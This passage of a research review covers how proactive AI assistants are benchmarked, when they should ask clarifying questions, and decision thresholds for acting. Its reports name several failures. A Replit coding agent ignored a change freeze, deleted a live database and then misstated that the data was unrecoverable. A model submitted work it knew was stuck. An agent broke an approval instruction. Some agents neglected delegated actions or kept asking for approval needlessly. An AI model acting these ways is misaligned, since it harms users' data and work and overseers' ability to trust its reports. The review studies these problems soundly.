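Predicting what the user wanted was harder still. The best model chose the right category 38.2% of the time. Searching for information makes up 35.1% of the volunteers' interactions with AI models, so if the test cases follow the same pattern, always answering "information" would do almost as well. The tests left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus, which might have done better.

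Because ProAgentBench uses recordings of real behaviour, it captures a need only if the user noticed it and took it to an AI model. When a student opens a chatbot to fix a formula, the recording shows a need that the agent could have anticipated by a minute or so. But if the student never notices that the formula is wrong, the need leaves no trace in the data, even though an attentive assistant would help most in that case. ProAgentBench therefore measures how well models predict requests, and provides little evidence about needs that users would never have raised.

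### Simulated users and silent changes

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants with a simulated user who, unlike a recording, can react to an offer of help. GPT-5-mini plays someone using a phone, moving from screen to screen as a person would, while the assistant under test watches. If the user has a half-finished shopping list and a flatmate writes that they are out of soap, the assistant might offer to add soap to the list. It carries out the offer only if the user accepts.

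Across 143 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did best, each reaching the goal in about 42% of attempts. Over four runs of each scenario, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at least once in 60.8% of scenarios but all four times in only 18.2%. An assistant that notices a need one time and misses it the next would be hard to rely on, because the user can't tell which needs it has missed.

The simulated user accepted 63.7% of the offers from Qwen 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a phone, but the model reached the goal only 18.5% of the time, so acceptance was a poor guide to success. Nathani and colleagues attribute this mostly to execution, because the model could often identify what the user wanted but then failed to do it.

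*VibeLifeBench*, published in August 2026, includes the newest models in any of these tests. It has 200 tasks from everyday life, such as planning a trip or handling a dispute with a landlord, and a typical task covers about 29 simulated days. Each task follows a script of messages, notifications and other events. About a fifth of the events, 1,483 in all, are silent, meaning that the agent isn't notified of them. For example, if a flight's status changes to "delayed", the agent will find out only if it checks the booking again when something else gives it a turn.

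Other needs exist from the start. In one task, a family is planning a 20-day trip to Japan. The mother's passport expires too soon, and the father is diabetic and has to carry his insulin on board with a doctor's letter. The user mentions neither problem, but the agent can work out both from the background material.

Fixed rules check the bookings, files, emails and replies that the agent leaves behind, so the test needs no LLM judge. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the seven models with 32.5 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 30.1. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lowest with 21.1. Opus 5 also passed the most checks classed as proactivity, at 33.6%.

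These low figures don't show that noticing is what holds the models back. Although the researchers call proactivity one of the largest weaknesses, it was Opus 5's second best of the five abilities they compared, ahead of record-keeping (28.0%) and safety and privacy (31.1%). The comparison is also rough, because they sorted the checks by keywords in their names. The most heavily weighted checks usually require a lasting record, and the researchers found that models' records rarely take the specific form the rules demand. An agent that spotted the delayed flight and messaged the user about it could still lose marks for not recording the delay properly. The main results compare models only with one another, so it is hard to say what a careful human assistant would score.

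### Invented users and model judges

Most of this evidence comes from situations that language models wrote, where each clue was planted with an intended response in mind. Many clues in real situations lead nowhere, so the synthetic tests could be easier than real situations. They could also be harder in places, if only one of several sensible responses counts as correct.

People turn to AI models in bursts, with several requests close together and then a long gap. Tang and colleagues measured this burstiness as B = (σ − μ)/(σ + μ), where μ is the average gap between requests and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. B is near 1 for extreme bursts and 0 for random timing. It was 0.787 for the volunteers' requests, but 0.166 when a language model decided at the same moments whether a user would ask for help. Synthetic examples were also less effective for training. A small Llama model trained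 on 741 real examples reached 74.0% accuracy on timing, compared with 62.1% when trained on the same number of synthetic ones. Part of that advantage may arise because the real examples and the test came from the same group of volunteers.

Simulated users have their own problems. They don't get tired or distracted, and Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user doesn't reproduce how much people's trust in an assistant varies. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of personal assistants, warns that a language model playing the user can leak information that gives the answer away. Its own simulated user has no access to the preferences that the assistant is supposed to infer.

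LLM judges can also be too generous. Before training their own judge, Lu and colleagues tried GPT-4o, which accepted every offer of help that human annotators thought the user didn't need. Such a judge would give high scores to an agent that constantly interrupts its user.

ProactBench's judge, GPT-5.4, is better than that, but it comes from the same company as the winning model, and it also planned the conversations and played the user. Harfi and colleagues had two other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, rejudge a quarter of the dialogues. GPT-5.5 still came first on the turns after the task seemed finished. With partial passes counted as half, however, its score fell from 52.9 to 35.7 under Claude and 33.7 under Kimi, and its lead over the runner-up shrank from 25.5 points to 8.2 and 5.0. The best model's 37.2% pass rate may therefore be too high. Human raters were slightly more generous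 than GPT-5.4, which is weak evidence in the other direction. On 45 replies from all three kinds of turn, the majority of raters gave the same mark as GPT-5.4 in 29 cases, a more generous one in 11 and a harsher one in five.

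## Asking for information that is missing

Some of what an assistant needs isn't in any file or earlier message, because only the user knows it. The assistant then has to ask or guess. Suppose a user sends a photo of a handwritten guest list and asks an assistant to book a restaurant for Friday. The assistant might ask any of these questions:

- "Is this for lunch or dinner?" The answer resolves an ambiguity in the present task.
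- "Could you take the photo again without your thumb over the last two names?" Here the assistant requests help in perceiving something.
- "If an invitation ever clashes with a family dinner, should I turn it down?" The booking doesn't depend on the answer, but a task next month might.

All three show initiative in the 1995 sense, but under the anticipatory definition only the question about future invitations clearly counts as proactive. The other two help with a request the user has already made.

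Researchers disagree about which questions to call proactive because they have different failures in mind. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contrasts asking with guessing what a blocked image shows or giving up, so it counts a request to move the obstacle as proactive. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is concerned with an assistant that remembers everything the user volunteers but never asks for more, and it studies only questions whose answers the current task doesn't need. Of the 12 other tests it compares with its own, six score questions, but only for what they contribute to the current task, so a model could do well on all six without ever asking for information it will need only later.

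### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Most research on clarifying questions concerns software, where a program can check whether the result works. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 real software problems and had GPT-4o shorten the descriptions. Six models tried to solve the problems from the short description alone, from the full one, or from the short one with a simulated user who knew the rest. The models seldom asked questions unless the prompt required it. When they had to ask, their success rates were up to 74% higher than with the short description alone, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full description.

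Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, let the agent decide whether to ask for missing information. Each of their 300 coding and database tasks has three to five gaps that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing. In one task, the agent has to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database with no definition of "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, who supplies the missing fact if the question is about a gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

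*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client and then writes the software without further help. The agent is instructed to ask, so the results show how much asking helps, but not whether an agent would ask without being told to. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed in the two newer studies. Trinh and colleagues count a task as complete if any of three attempts succeeds.

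| Study and model | Cannot ask | Can ask | Has all the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues, database tasks: Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0 | 39.3 | 90.7 |
| The same: GPT-5.4 | Near 0 | 17.3 | 86.0 |
| Trinh and colleagues, coding tasks: Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0 | 9.4 | 69.1 |
| The same: GPT-5.4 | Near 0 | 1.3 | 67.3 |
| Li and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| Li and colleagues: GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

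The scores that Trinh and colleagues report are very low partly because an agent that misses one gap fails the whole task. Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it found each gap with that probability, independently of the others, it would find all four gaps in a task only about 14% of the time. On the coding tasks it found 35% of the gaps, and only 26% of its questions were relevant to any gap.

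The two GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and carried on with a wrong assumption. Opus 4.6 noticed more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classified as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Questions are hard to plan because many gaps only become visible once the work has begun. When Opus 4.6 could read a database task but couldn't inspect the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. But Li and colleagues found that agents did worse when they could go on asking questions while they wrote the code. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%, the only two models tested this way. The researchers suspect that the agents mixed up new answers with assumptions they should have dropped. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) reports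 a similar problem. When a simulated user revealed the requirements bit by bit, the strongest models solved roughly half as many tasks, and they often forgot requirements or introduced bugs after learning them.

Newer models do better when they are told to ask. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of Li and colleagues' tasks, the best result of nine models. But all nine stopped asking early, when the client had fully explained an average of only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the original request, depending on the model. The agents could work out some of the others from the files they had.

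### How often Claude Code asks

At least one coding agent asks for clarification fairly often in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. The software company Cosmic reports on its blog that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

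The contrast with the silent models of *Ambig-SWE* probably has several causes. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and Claude Code has features, such as a planning mode, that encourage questions. Many of its stops also had little to do with missing information. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, the most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 12% were to request passwords or other access.

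Anthropic takes the increase in questions on more complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. The data can't settle this, because they don't show how often Claude Code should have asked and didn't. An agent that asked at random, but more often in long tasks, would produce a similar pattern. The figures do show that current agents sometimes ask, but the 26% of relevant questions in the coding test gives some reason to doubt that they ask about the right things.

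### Asking for a better view

A model that answers questions about images can't move a box or wipe a lens, but it can ask the user to. De Min and colleagues used ProactiveBench to test whether 22 models would ask for this kind of help. (ProactiveBench is unrelated to ProactBench, the test with the car-loading conversation.) The images came from seven existing collections and included objects hidden behind blocks, blurred photographs, and drawings that stop after the first stroke.

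In the main version, the model sees an image and a question such as "what is this object?". It can choose one of four answers, say that it doesn't know, or pick a suggestion such as moving the block, which gives it a clearer image and another try. A wrong answer or "I don't know" ends the attempt. The researchers removed images that models could often identify at first sight, leaving 7,557.

With a clear view, the models identified 79.8% of the objects on average. When they had to ask for that view, they succeeded in about 17.5% of cases, even though the useful request was on the list of options. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, never identified an object hidden behind the blocks.

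Larger and newer models did not ask for missing information more often. The smallest InternVL3 model, with one billion parameters, succeeded in 27.1% of cases, and a version eight times larger in 12.7%. LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, tied with GPT-5.2 at 24.8%. The small models' higher scores may not reflect better judgement. De Min and colleagues replaced the useful suggestions with absurd ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a drawing. Some of the models that had asked most often kept choosing suggestions, and one chose them more often than before. These models were apparently avoiding the answer "I don't know" rather than identifying what would help.

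Hints had a similar effect. When the prompt mentioned that moving the object in front might reveal what was behind it, the models chose suggestions much more often, but average accuracy rose only to 25.8%, no better than picking at random. In 16% of cases they kept asking until they reached the limit and never answered the question. In another version, where the models had to answer in their own words, even the best one proposed a useful step in only 10.7% of its replies.

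The test gives a model that says "I can't tell, something is in the way" the same score as one that invents an answer, even though a person who hears the first reply will probably move the object. Most of the models were also small, and none dates from after 2025. The results show that models could recognise objects without habitually asking for missing information, but they are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

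### An invitation to a crowded event

A question that matters only for future tasks is harder to think of, because nothing in the current task calls for it. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a user who avoids crowded or loud events but has never told the assistant this. In an early session, the user asks for help with a related task, such as planning an evening out. The assistant could ask whether the user minds crowds, but it can finish the task without knowing, so it doesn't ask, and the session record contains nothing about crowds. Some sessions later, an invitation to a crowded event arrives while the user is offline, and the assistant accepts it. If it had asked during the earlier task, it would have known to decline.

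The ATRBench test has 20 invented users with 284 hidden preferences between them. GPT-5.4 wrote the preferences, and the researchers kept only those that a helpful agent wouldn't follow by default. One user, for instance, wants to review culturally sensitive messages before they go out. Each preference has one test task that depends on it. The researchers checked each task with simulated agents. Most of the agents had to get the task right when they knew the preference and wrong when they didn't.

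Before the test tasks, the agent helps each user with an average of 28 everyday jobs, such as booking a table or sorting email. The researchers didn't write these jobs around the hidden preferences, but about 72% of the preferences concern a kind of action that comes up in at least one job. The language model that plays the user isn't given the preferences, so it can't reveal them. Two other models check whether the agent has asked about a lasting preference and whether the question matches one on the hidden list. If it matches, the simulated user gives a prepared answer; otherwise, it expresses no strong preference.

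The user is offline during the test tasks, and a program checks the agent's first relevant action. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash accepted an invitation after finding that it overlapped with another event, although the user's preference called for a tentative reply. The agent then tried to reschedule but got no credit, because an absent user couldn't have corrected the first reply.

### Not asking or not remembering

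An assistant that accepts the crowded invitation may never have asked about crowds, or it may have asked and then lost or ignored the answer. To separate these explanations, ATRBench gives every agent the full transcripts of its earlier sessions, so no memory software can drop an answer, and the researchers record which preferences each agent obtained. In an oracle condition, the agent skips the everyday jobs and is given the relevant preference.

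They tested eight models available by mid-2026. Besides the ordinary and oracle conditions, they tried two prompts. In one, they told the agent that it may ask about lasting preferences, and that questions use up the user's patience but can prevent later errors. In the other, they required the agent to ask exactly one such question per session. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that each of five of the models got right.

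| | No mention of asking | May ask | Must ask once per session | Receives the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 24.9 | 88.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 32.1 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.1 | 32.0 | 26.5 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 93.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 18.2 | 82.5 |

Giving the agents the user's preference raised accuracy by 62.1 to 76.6 percentage points across all eight models, so they could do the tasks once they knew what the user wanted. This oracle condition is somewhat easier than real use, since the agent sees one relevant sentence instead of 28 transcripts. But agents usually applied the preferences they had obtained by asking. Under the "may ask" prompt, the four models that obtained enough preferences to judge followed 78% to 100% of them. Forgetting can therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

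Prompting closed little of the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, gaining 11.9 of a possible 76.6 points (15.5%) under the "may ask" prompt. Six of the eight models hardly ever asked under that prompt, and GPT-5.4 asked in about one session in a hundred. Under the stricter prompt, seven models asked in nearly every session, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched a hidden preference. No model obtained more than 16% of the preferences.

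That hit rate may be less bad than it sounds. A user ordering garden plants could have firm views on price, delivery, packaging or native species, and nothing in the order reveals which of these is on the hidden list. A sensible question about anything not on that list counts as a miss. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects each model's prior assumptions about which preferences are worth asking about. A human assistant would probably miss often too, but the comparison with an oracle doesn't show how often.

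### What a question costs

ATRBench is set up to reward asking, because every test task depends on a preference that the user never volunteers, and the simulated user never gets annoyed. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of coding agents, warns that excess questions waste the user's effort and can fill the context with irrelevant information. Training can also reward questions too generously. When De Min and colleagues gave equal rewards for a useful request and a correct answer, one small model made about 15 requests per image and rarely answered.

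Wu and colleagues recognise the cost in their formal statement of the problem. They define the value of an agent's way of asking, π, as

V(π) = E[U(τ; I*, π)] − C(π)

Here τ is a future task, I* is the user's true preferences, and U measures how well the agent's actions fit them. E is the average over the tasks the user is likely to bring, and C is the burden of the questions. Under this definition, an agent that pesters its user with questions can score badly even if it learns a lot.

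This answers the objection in principle, but none of the published scores subtracts C. The main result is accuracy on the test tasks, and the number of questions is reported separately. The published averages still allow a rough estimate of the effect of subtracting C. Each user has about 28 everyday sessions and 14 test tasks. Compared with runs where asking was not mentioned, Opus 4.7 made roughly one mistake fewer per user when it was allowed to ask, and roughly one and a half fewer when it had to ask every time. It asked each user about four questions in the first case and about 29 in the second. The 25 extra questions prevented about half a mistake, which is worthwhile only if a mistake is at least about 50 times as bad as a question. Even that difference may be due to chance, because repeated runs with two other models often differed by a few points.

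The ranking could also change if it took into account how many questions each model asks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy under the "may ask" prompt, but it asked each user about 23 questions. That is nearly six times as many as Opus 4.7 asked, yet Gemini avoided less than twice as many mistakes.

These sums depend on the test's assumption that each preference matters exactly once. A real user's dislike of crowds might affect 50 invitations or none. The formula allows for this by averaging over likely future tasks, but ATRBench fixes those tasks in advance, so it can't show how many questions a real user should have to answer. That number depends on how one weighs interruptions in general.

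Trinh and colleagues use a score that penalizes irrelevant questions. Like an F1 score, it combines the share of gaps an agent asks about with the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four out of five gaps gets only 14.5%. However, the penalty for an irrelevant question doesn't depend on whether the agent is about to rename a file or delete a database.

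The drawbacks of asking don't excuse the models' results on ATRBench. An agent that asked fewer, better-targeted questions would gain on both sides of the formula, and the models targeted their questions poorly even when they had to ask. A stronger objection is that the assistant often doesn't need to ask in advance. It could leave the invitation open until the user is back and ask then, when the answer is certain to matter. ATRBench gives no credit for this, although OpenAI's dots already wait for approval before they place an order. Waiting works for a party next month, but not for an invitation that needs a reply before the user lands.

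## Deciding when to act, when to wait and how far to go

An assistant that receives an urgent invitation while its user is on a plane has to accept it, decline it or leave it unanswered without knowing what the user wants. Any of these could be a mistake, so the best choice depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. Horvitz turned this idea into a rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), and research on proactive agents still builds on it.

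### The threshold rule

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, developed the rule for LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened. If the sender seemed to be proposing a meeting, LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment. A text classifier, first trained on about 1,000 emails, estimated the probability p that the user wanted this.

There are four possible outcomes, because the program either acts or stays silent and the user either needs help or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility u, a number for how good it is for the user. The expected utilities of the two choices are:

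- Acting: p × u(act, need) + (1 − p) × u(act, no need)
- Staying silent: p × u(silent, need) + (1 − p) × u(silent, no need)

Let B be the benefit of warranted help, which is u(act, need) − u(silent, need). Let C be the cost of a false alarm, which is u(silent, no need) − u(act, no need). Acting is then better when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that p has to exceed the threshold

p* = C/(C + B)

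Suppose a filled-in appointment saves the user six minutes when it is welcome and wastes two when it is not. The threshold is 2/(2 + 6) = 0.25, so the program should act whenever there is more than a one-in-four chance that the user wants the appointment. It can be wrong more often than right and still save time overall, because an unwanted appointment wastes only a third of the time that a welcome one saves.

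How often needs arise also affects whether such a program saves time overall. Suppose that 5% of emails call for an appointment, and that the program catches 80% of these but also acts on 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 emails, it correctly acts on 40 of the 50 that call for an appointment and wrongly acts on 95 of the other 950. It is right in 40 of 135 cases, or about 30%, which is above the threshold. The user saves 240 minutes and loses 190. If each false alarm wastes three minutes instead, the threshold rises to 33% and the loss to 285 minutes, so the program is no longer worth running, even though it notices needs just as well.

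When needs are rare, cutting false alarms helps more than catching the last few needs. If each false alarm wastes three minutes, a program that caught all 50 needs but also acted on 10% of the other emails would save 15 minutes overall. A program that caught only 40 needs but acted on 5% of the other emails would save about 98 minutes.

In the test by Lu and colleagues, 48% of GPT-4o's offers of help were right, so by the same arithmetic they would be well worth making at a threshold of 0.25. But the fuller scores in *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) imply that GPT-4o made an offer at about 95% of the events, so its success rate mostly reflects how often help was welcome in the test. On a working day when one event in 20 calls for help, a model that offered it nearly every time would be right about 5% of the time, far below the threshold.

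The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. If an agent estimates a 30% chance of need on each of 100 occasions, the user should need help on about 30 of them. Fu and colleagues trained a small model to estimate the probability that the user needs help (p_need) and the probability that the user will accept an offer. The model offers help if the probability of acceptance is at least C/(C + p_need × B), where B now stands for the harm of missing a need. With the values from the calendar example, this threshold is 25% if the need is certain, but 77% if the chance of need is only 10%. When the estimated probability of acceptance is close to the threshold, the model reasons for longer before deciding.

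On the events from Lu and colleagues' test, 22.9% of the trained model's offers were false alarms, and it caught nearly 99% of the needs. The untrained version had a false-alarm rate of 26.7% and caught 73.8%. But when the researchers tested the thresholds without the rest of the system, a fixed cut-off of 0.5 produced fewer false alarms than the formula (28.2% of offers, against 31.7%) and caught more needs. A threshold based on the two costs alone did worst, with false alarms making up 40.3% of offers. The researchers blame poorly calibrated estimates of need. An agent with unreliable probabilities can therefore do worse with the right formula than with a fixed cut-off.

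### Asking first and waiting

LookOut could also ask the user instead of acting or staying silent. Asking is usually worth a little less than acting when the need is real, because the user has to answer, but it does less harm when there is no need. Suppose that asking "Shall I put this in the calendar?" saves five minutes if the answer is yes and wastes half a minute if it is no. The program should then stay silent when the probability of a yes is below 9%, ask between 9% and 60%, and act without asking above 60%. At 30%, acting would be better than silence, but asking would be better than either.

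Horvitz also let the thresholds vary with the user's circumstances. The threshold for acting should rise when the user is concentrating on something else, because an interruption is then more disruptive, and fall when the user is in a hurry, because missing a need then does more harm. LookOut also waited before offering help, and it waited longer when the email was longer, because people spent more time reading long emails before they wanted the calendar. If the user ignored its question, it displayed an apology and disappeared.

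A probability above the threshold may not justify acting now. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such decisions, points out that a silent agent can look again and act later. The survey therefore compares the best available intervention with the value of staying silent for now and choosing well afterwards.

The program that is 30% sure the user wants an appointment saves an average of 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.4 minutes by acting at once. If the user will answer the email in ten minutes, which will settle whether the meeting is going ahead, and help will still save five minutes by then, waiting saves an average of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 minutes, so the program should wait. If somebody else is about to take the last free slot and late help would save only one minute, waiting saves an average of 0.3 minutes, so the program should act immediately.

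### Why the costs and benefits are hard to measure

The minutes in these examples are invented, and researchers have few real figures to replace them. An's *When Should the Agent Speak?* surveys research on when always-on assistants such as smart glasses should intervene, using a version of the same rule. It finds two bodies of research that have hardly cited each other. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers carefully modelled the drawbacks of interrupting people but had no assistant capable of making much use of the models. Since 2024, researchers have had capable agents but have studied the drawbacks separately. Some penalise false alarms, while others consider mental effort, breaches of social norms or computing power, and nobody has combined these factors.

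It is difficult to observe how disruptive an interruption would be, because that depends on what the user is thinking about. Someone staring at a screen may be bored or about to solve a problem. *Learning and Reasoning About Interruption*, an older paper, describes models that estimate the disruption from computer activity, sound, video and calendar entries. Recent systems also have to guess. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes ProMemAssist, which estimates the state of the wearer's working memory and then delivers, postpones or discards each message. In tests, it delivered messages more selectively and caused less frustration.

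An agent has difficulty estimating the benefit of intervening because it learns only from the interventions it makes. Users reject unwanted help, but when the agent stays silent, it doesn't find out whether they would have welcomed an offer. Tang, Cao and colleagues warn that a system trained on acceptances will come to favour moments when people readily accept help, and may overlook other people who would have benefited.

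Researchers in mobile health avoid this problem with randomised trials. An app that encourages people to walk can decide at random whether to send a prompt at each suitable moment, then count the steps that follow. The difference in steps between moments with and without a prompt shows the prompt's effect. An points out that a general assistant has no comparable outcome to count. The value of a warning about an expiring passport and the value of a draft email can't be measured on the same scale, so developers have no agreed and validated reward for training an agent's timing. An proposes a test that includes an explicit penalty for interruptions, and a trial on 131.5 hours of labelled material showed that its scores could be used to tell different policies apart. The trial is a useful check on the scoring, but it doesn't establish how much harm a real interruption does.

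It is doubtful that a conversation has only one correct moment for an AI to speak. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), a study of group chats, notes that most timing tests accept only one point as right and often use synthetic conversations. The study instead keeps the agent's contribution fixed and compares its timing with participants' judgements.

### How far to go

An agent that has decided to help must also choose its intervention depth. Oh and colleagues distinguish three levels: the agent can prepare material without showing it, suggest something for the user to review, or act without further confirmation. After the airline's email about the earlier flight, for example, the agent could draft a new plan for the morning and keep it ready, show the plan to the user, or move the appointments itself.

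Each level has its own threshold. Preparing a plan uses only computing power, so it can be worthwhile even if the user probably won't need it. If a suggestion saves six minutes when it is right and wastes two when it is wrong, the threshold is again 0.25. If moving an appointment saves six minutes when it is right but wastes an hour when it is wrong, the threshold is 60/66, or 0.91. An agent that is 50% sure should therefore suggest the change but not make it.

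Under this rule, a large enough benefit could make almost any action look worthwhile, including spending the user's money without permission. Tang, Cao and colleagues therefore treat permission as a hard limit. In their model, the agent first excludes every action that the user hasn't authorised or that is too likely to cause severe harm. It then weighs the benefits and drawbacks of the remaining actions. The agent also can't infer permission from behaviour, so a user who has accepted ten suggestions hasn't agreed to the eleventh, though the agent can ask.

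The drawback of a hard limit is that it also applies in emergencies. An agent forbidden to touch the water supply will let a burst pipe run while its user sleeps. The user could have allowed an exception, but only if they had foreseen the leak.

### Proactivity-Gym

Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym, published in September 2026, to test whether agents do useful work, schedule it sensibly and go as far as the user wants. They wrote ten scenarios by hand, on subjects such as research, travel, shopping and health. Each covers seven to ten simulated days and contains 10 to 19 tasks. The agent can use tools and records, and its actions affect what happens later.

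In one scenario, a user called Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. A good agent works out that Jordan also needs a £10 cable to connect it to a laptop, and arranges to check the stock the next morning. By then, Jordan has only 20 minutes for a phone session, which is too short for both reviewing the purchase (10 minutes) and discussing the warranty (20 minutes). Orders close at noon, whereas Jordan has 30 days to add the warranty, so the agent should deal with the purchase and postpone the warranty. Later in the week, photos of the delivery show that the shop has sent the wrong cable. The agent should prepare a request for a replacement and point out that Jordan's spare cable will do for Saturday's class.

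Every scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how much they delegate. The first wants to approve changes beforehand, the second lets the agent prepare things within the task, and the third authorises certain actions in advance. Only the third version of Jordan lets the agent place the £160 order without asking. A language model writes the user's replies, but fixed rules determine what the user approves, so an agent can't get permission by being persuasive.

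The main scores are:

- **Task work**, from 0 to 100, which combines fixed checks with the marks of two LLM judges. It covers explicit requests, unstated needs and the quality of the result.
- **Scheduling**, the percentage of runs in which the agent gives the urgent task priority and explicitly postpones the competing one. Each scenario has one such conflict.
- **Depth**, the percentage of tasks on which the agent goes exactly as far as that user wants.

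The researchers tested nine models in 23 combinations of model and harness, and ran each combination 90 times. The table shows averages across harnesses for six of the models and splits scheduling into its two parts, which an agent has to get right together.

| | Task work | Scheduling | Urgent task chosen | Other task postponed | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 54.4 | 52.4 |
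| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 16.7 | 57.2 | 18.1 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 17.8 | 63.3 | 18.6 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.6 | 10.8 | 53.3 | 11.1 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.5 | 3.7 | 32.8 | 3.7 | 46.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 20.5 | 0.2 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 42.1 |

Opus 5 led on all three main scores. Every other model averaged below 20% on scheduling, though GPT-5.6 Sol reached 25.6% with one harness. Models could score low even when they chose the right priority. Sol chose the urgent task in 63% of runs but explicitly postponed the other in only 19%. For example, an agent that reviewed the purchase with Jordan but never mentioned the warranty would score zero.

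That is fair if the agent has forgotten the warranty, but harsh if Jordan remembers it anyway. A separate score for the postponed task's plan doesn't distinguish these cases, because an agent that says nothing gets zero there too. The scheduling results also come from only ten conflicts, and the two judges often disagreed about the urgent task. One gave credit for it in 57% of runs and the other in 31%.

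Even the best model misjudged depth, or how far to go, on nearly half the tasks. Many of these errors came from doing too little. When the user had delegated an action, the agents made no valid attempt at it in 77% of cases, and Opus 5 made none in 46%. Skill at task work made little difference to depth. Qwen 3.5 2B did less than a third as well as Opus 5 on task work but came within about ten points of it on depth. A model may be able to earn much of the depth score by habit, for instance by making suggestions regardless of what the user prefers.

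Oh and colleagues switched reasoning off in the main runs, so the scores probably understate what the models can do. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's depth score barely changed with reasoning on. The nine models tested don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### What 30 people would accept

The simulated users can't show how people feel about unrequested help. Oh and colleagues therefore asked 30 students and professionals, all familiar with language models, to judge 14 written scenarios. In one, a user finishing a job application with an AI service has ten usage points left and needs eight for the application. The agent could use six points now to summarise the user's work history for the next application, or do this overnight, after the allowance renews.

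Participants accepted correct help that competed with ongoing work in only 26.7% of cases. They accepted overnight help in 97.8%, even though they would have to correct it the next morning. In terms of the threshold rule, the overnight work kept most of its benefit while avoiding most of the downside.

The contrast is so large partly because the immediate help did real damage. Someone might refuse it to keep the points they need for today's deadline, even if interruptions don't bother them. A fairer comparison is a version where immediate help took only ten minutes to review and threatened neither the deadline nor the user's resources. Even then, 64.4% preferred to have the work done overnight. One participant who preferred immediate help explained that an agent working overnight might go in the wrong direction with nobody there to correct it.

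Participants also read logs of an agent's behaviour over a simulated week and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5 at three points. In one log, the user of a language-learning app tells the agent to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. The agent asks on Tuesday, but on Thursday it adds a session without asking. The session is sensible and doesn't clash with anything.

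On average, trust fell by 1.86 points when an agent that had respected the user's wishes stopped doing so, and rose by 1.27 when one that had ignored them began to comply. When an agent went wrong once and then behaved well again, trust ended at 3.43, down from 4.43 at the start, even though participants rated the appropriateness of its last action at 4.71.

This makes false alarms more harmful than a count of wasted minutes suggests. Suppose one unwanted action leads the calendar user to ignore the next useful one, which would have saved six minutes. The false alarm then loses the user eight minutes instead of two, and the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.57, so the program that is right 30% of the time should stay silent.

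People also seem to object more when an agent goes too far than when it does too little. Participants chose between an agent that did complete work but ignored the user's wishes about approval and one that respected those wishes but left out a detail. When the user wanted to approve actions first, 68.3% of choices went to the agent that left out a detail. When the user had delegated the job and the other agent asked for approval anyway, only 15.0% did. The models' tendency to hold back in Proactivity-Gym may therefore be the less damaging fault, though it still annoys people. One participant stopped trusting an agent that kept asking for approval after being told not to.

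These results come from people imagining themselves as somebody else, and the log describes an agent clearly breaking a repeated instruction. People might be more forgiving of an agent that misjudges a preference nobody has stated.

### Agents that did more than anyone asked

Real agents sometimes go much further than adding a review session. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly said that the data could not be restored. The agent said it had panicked when it saw empty query results, though a model's explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced a stricter separation between test and live databases.

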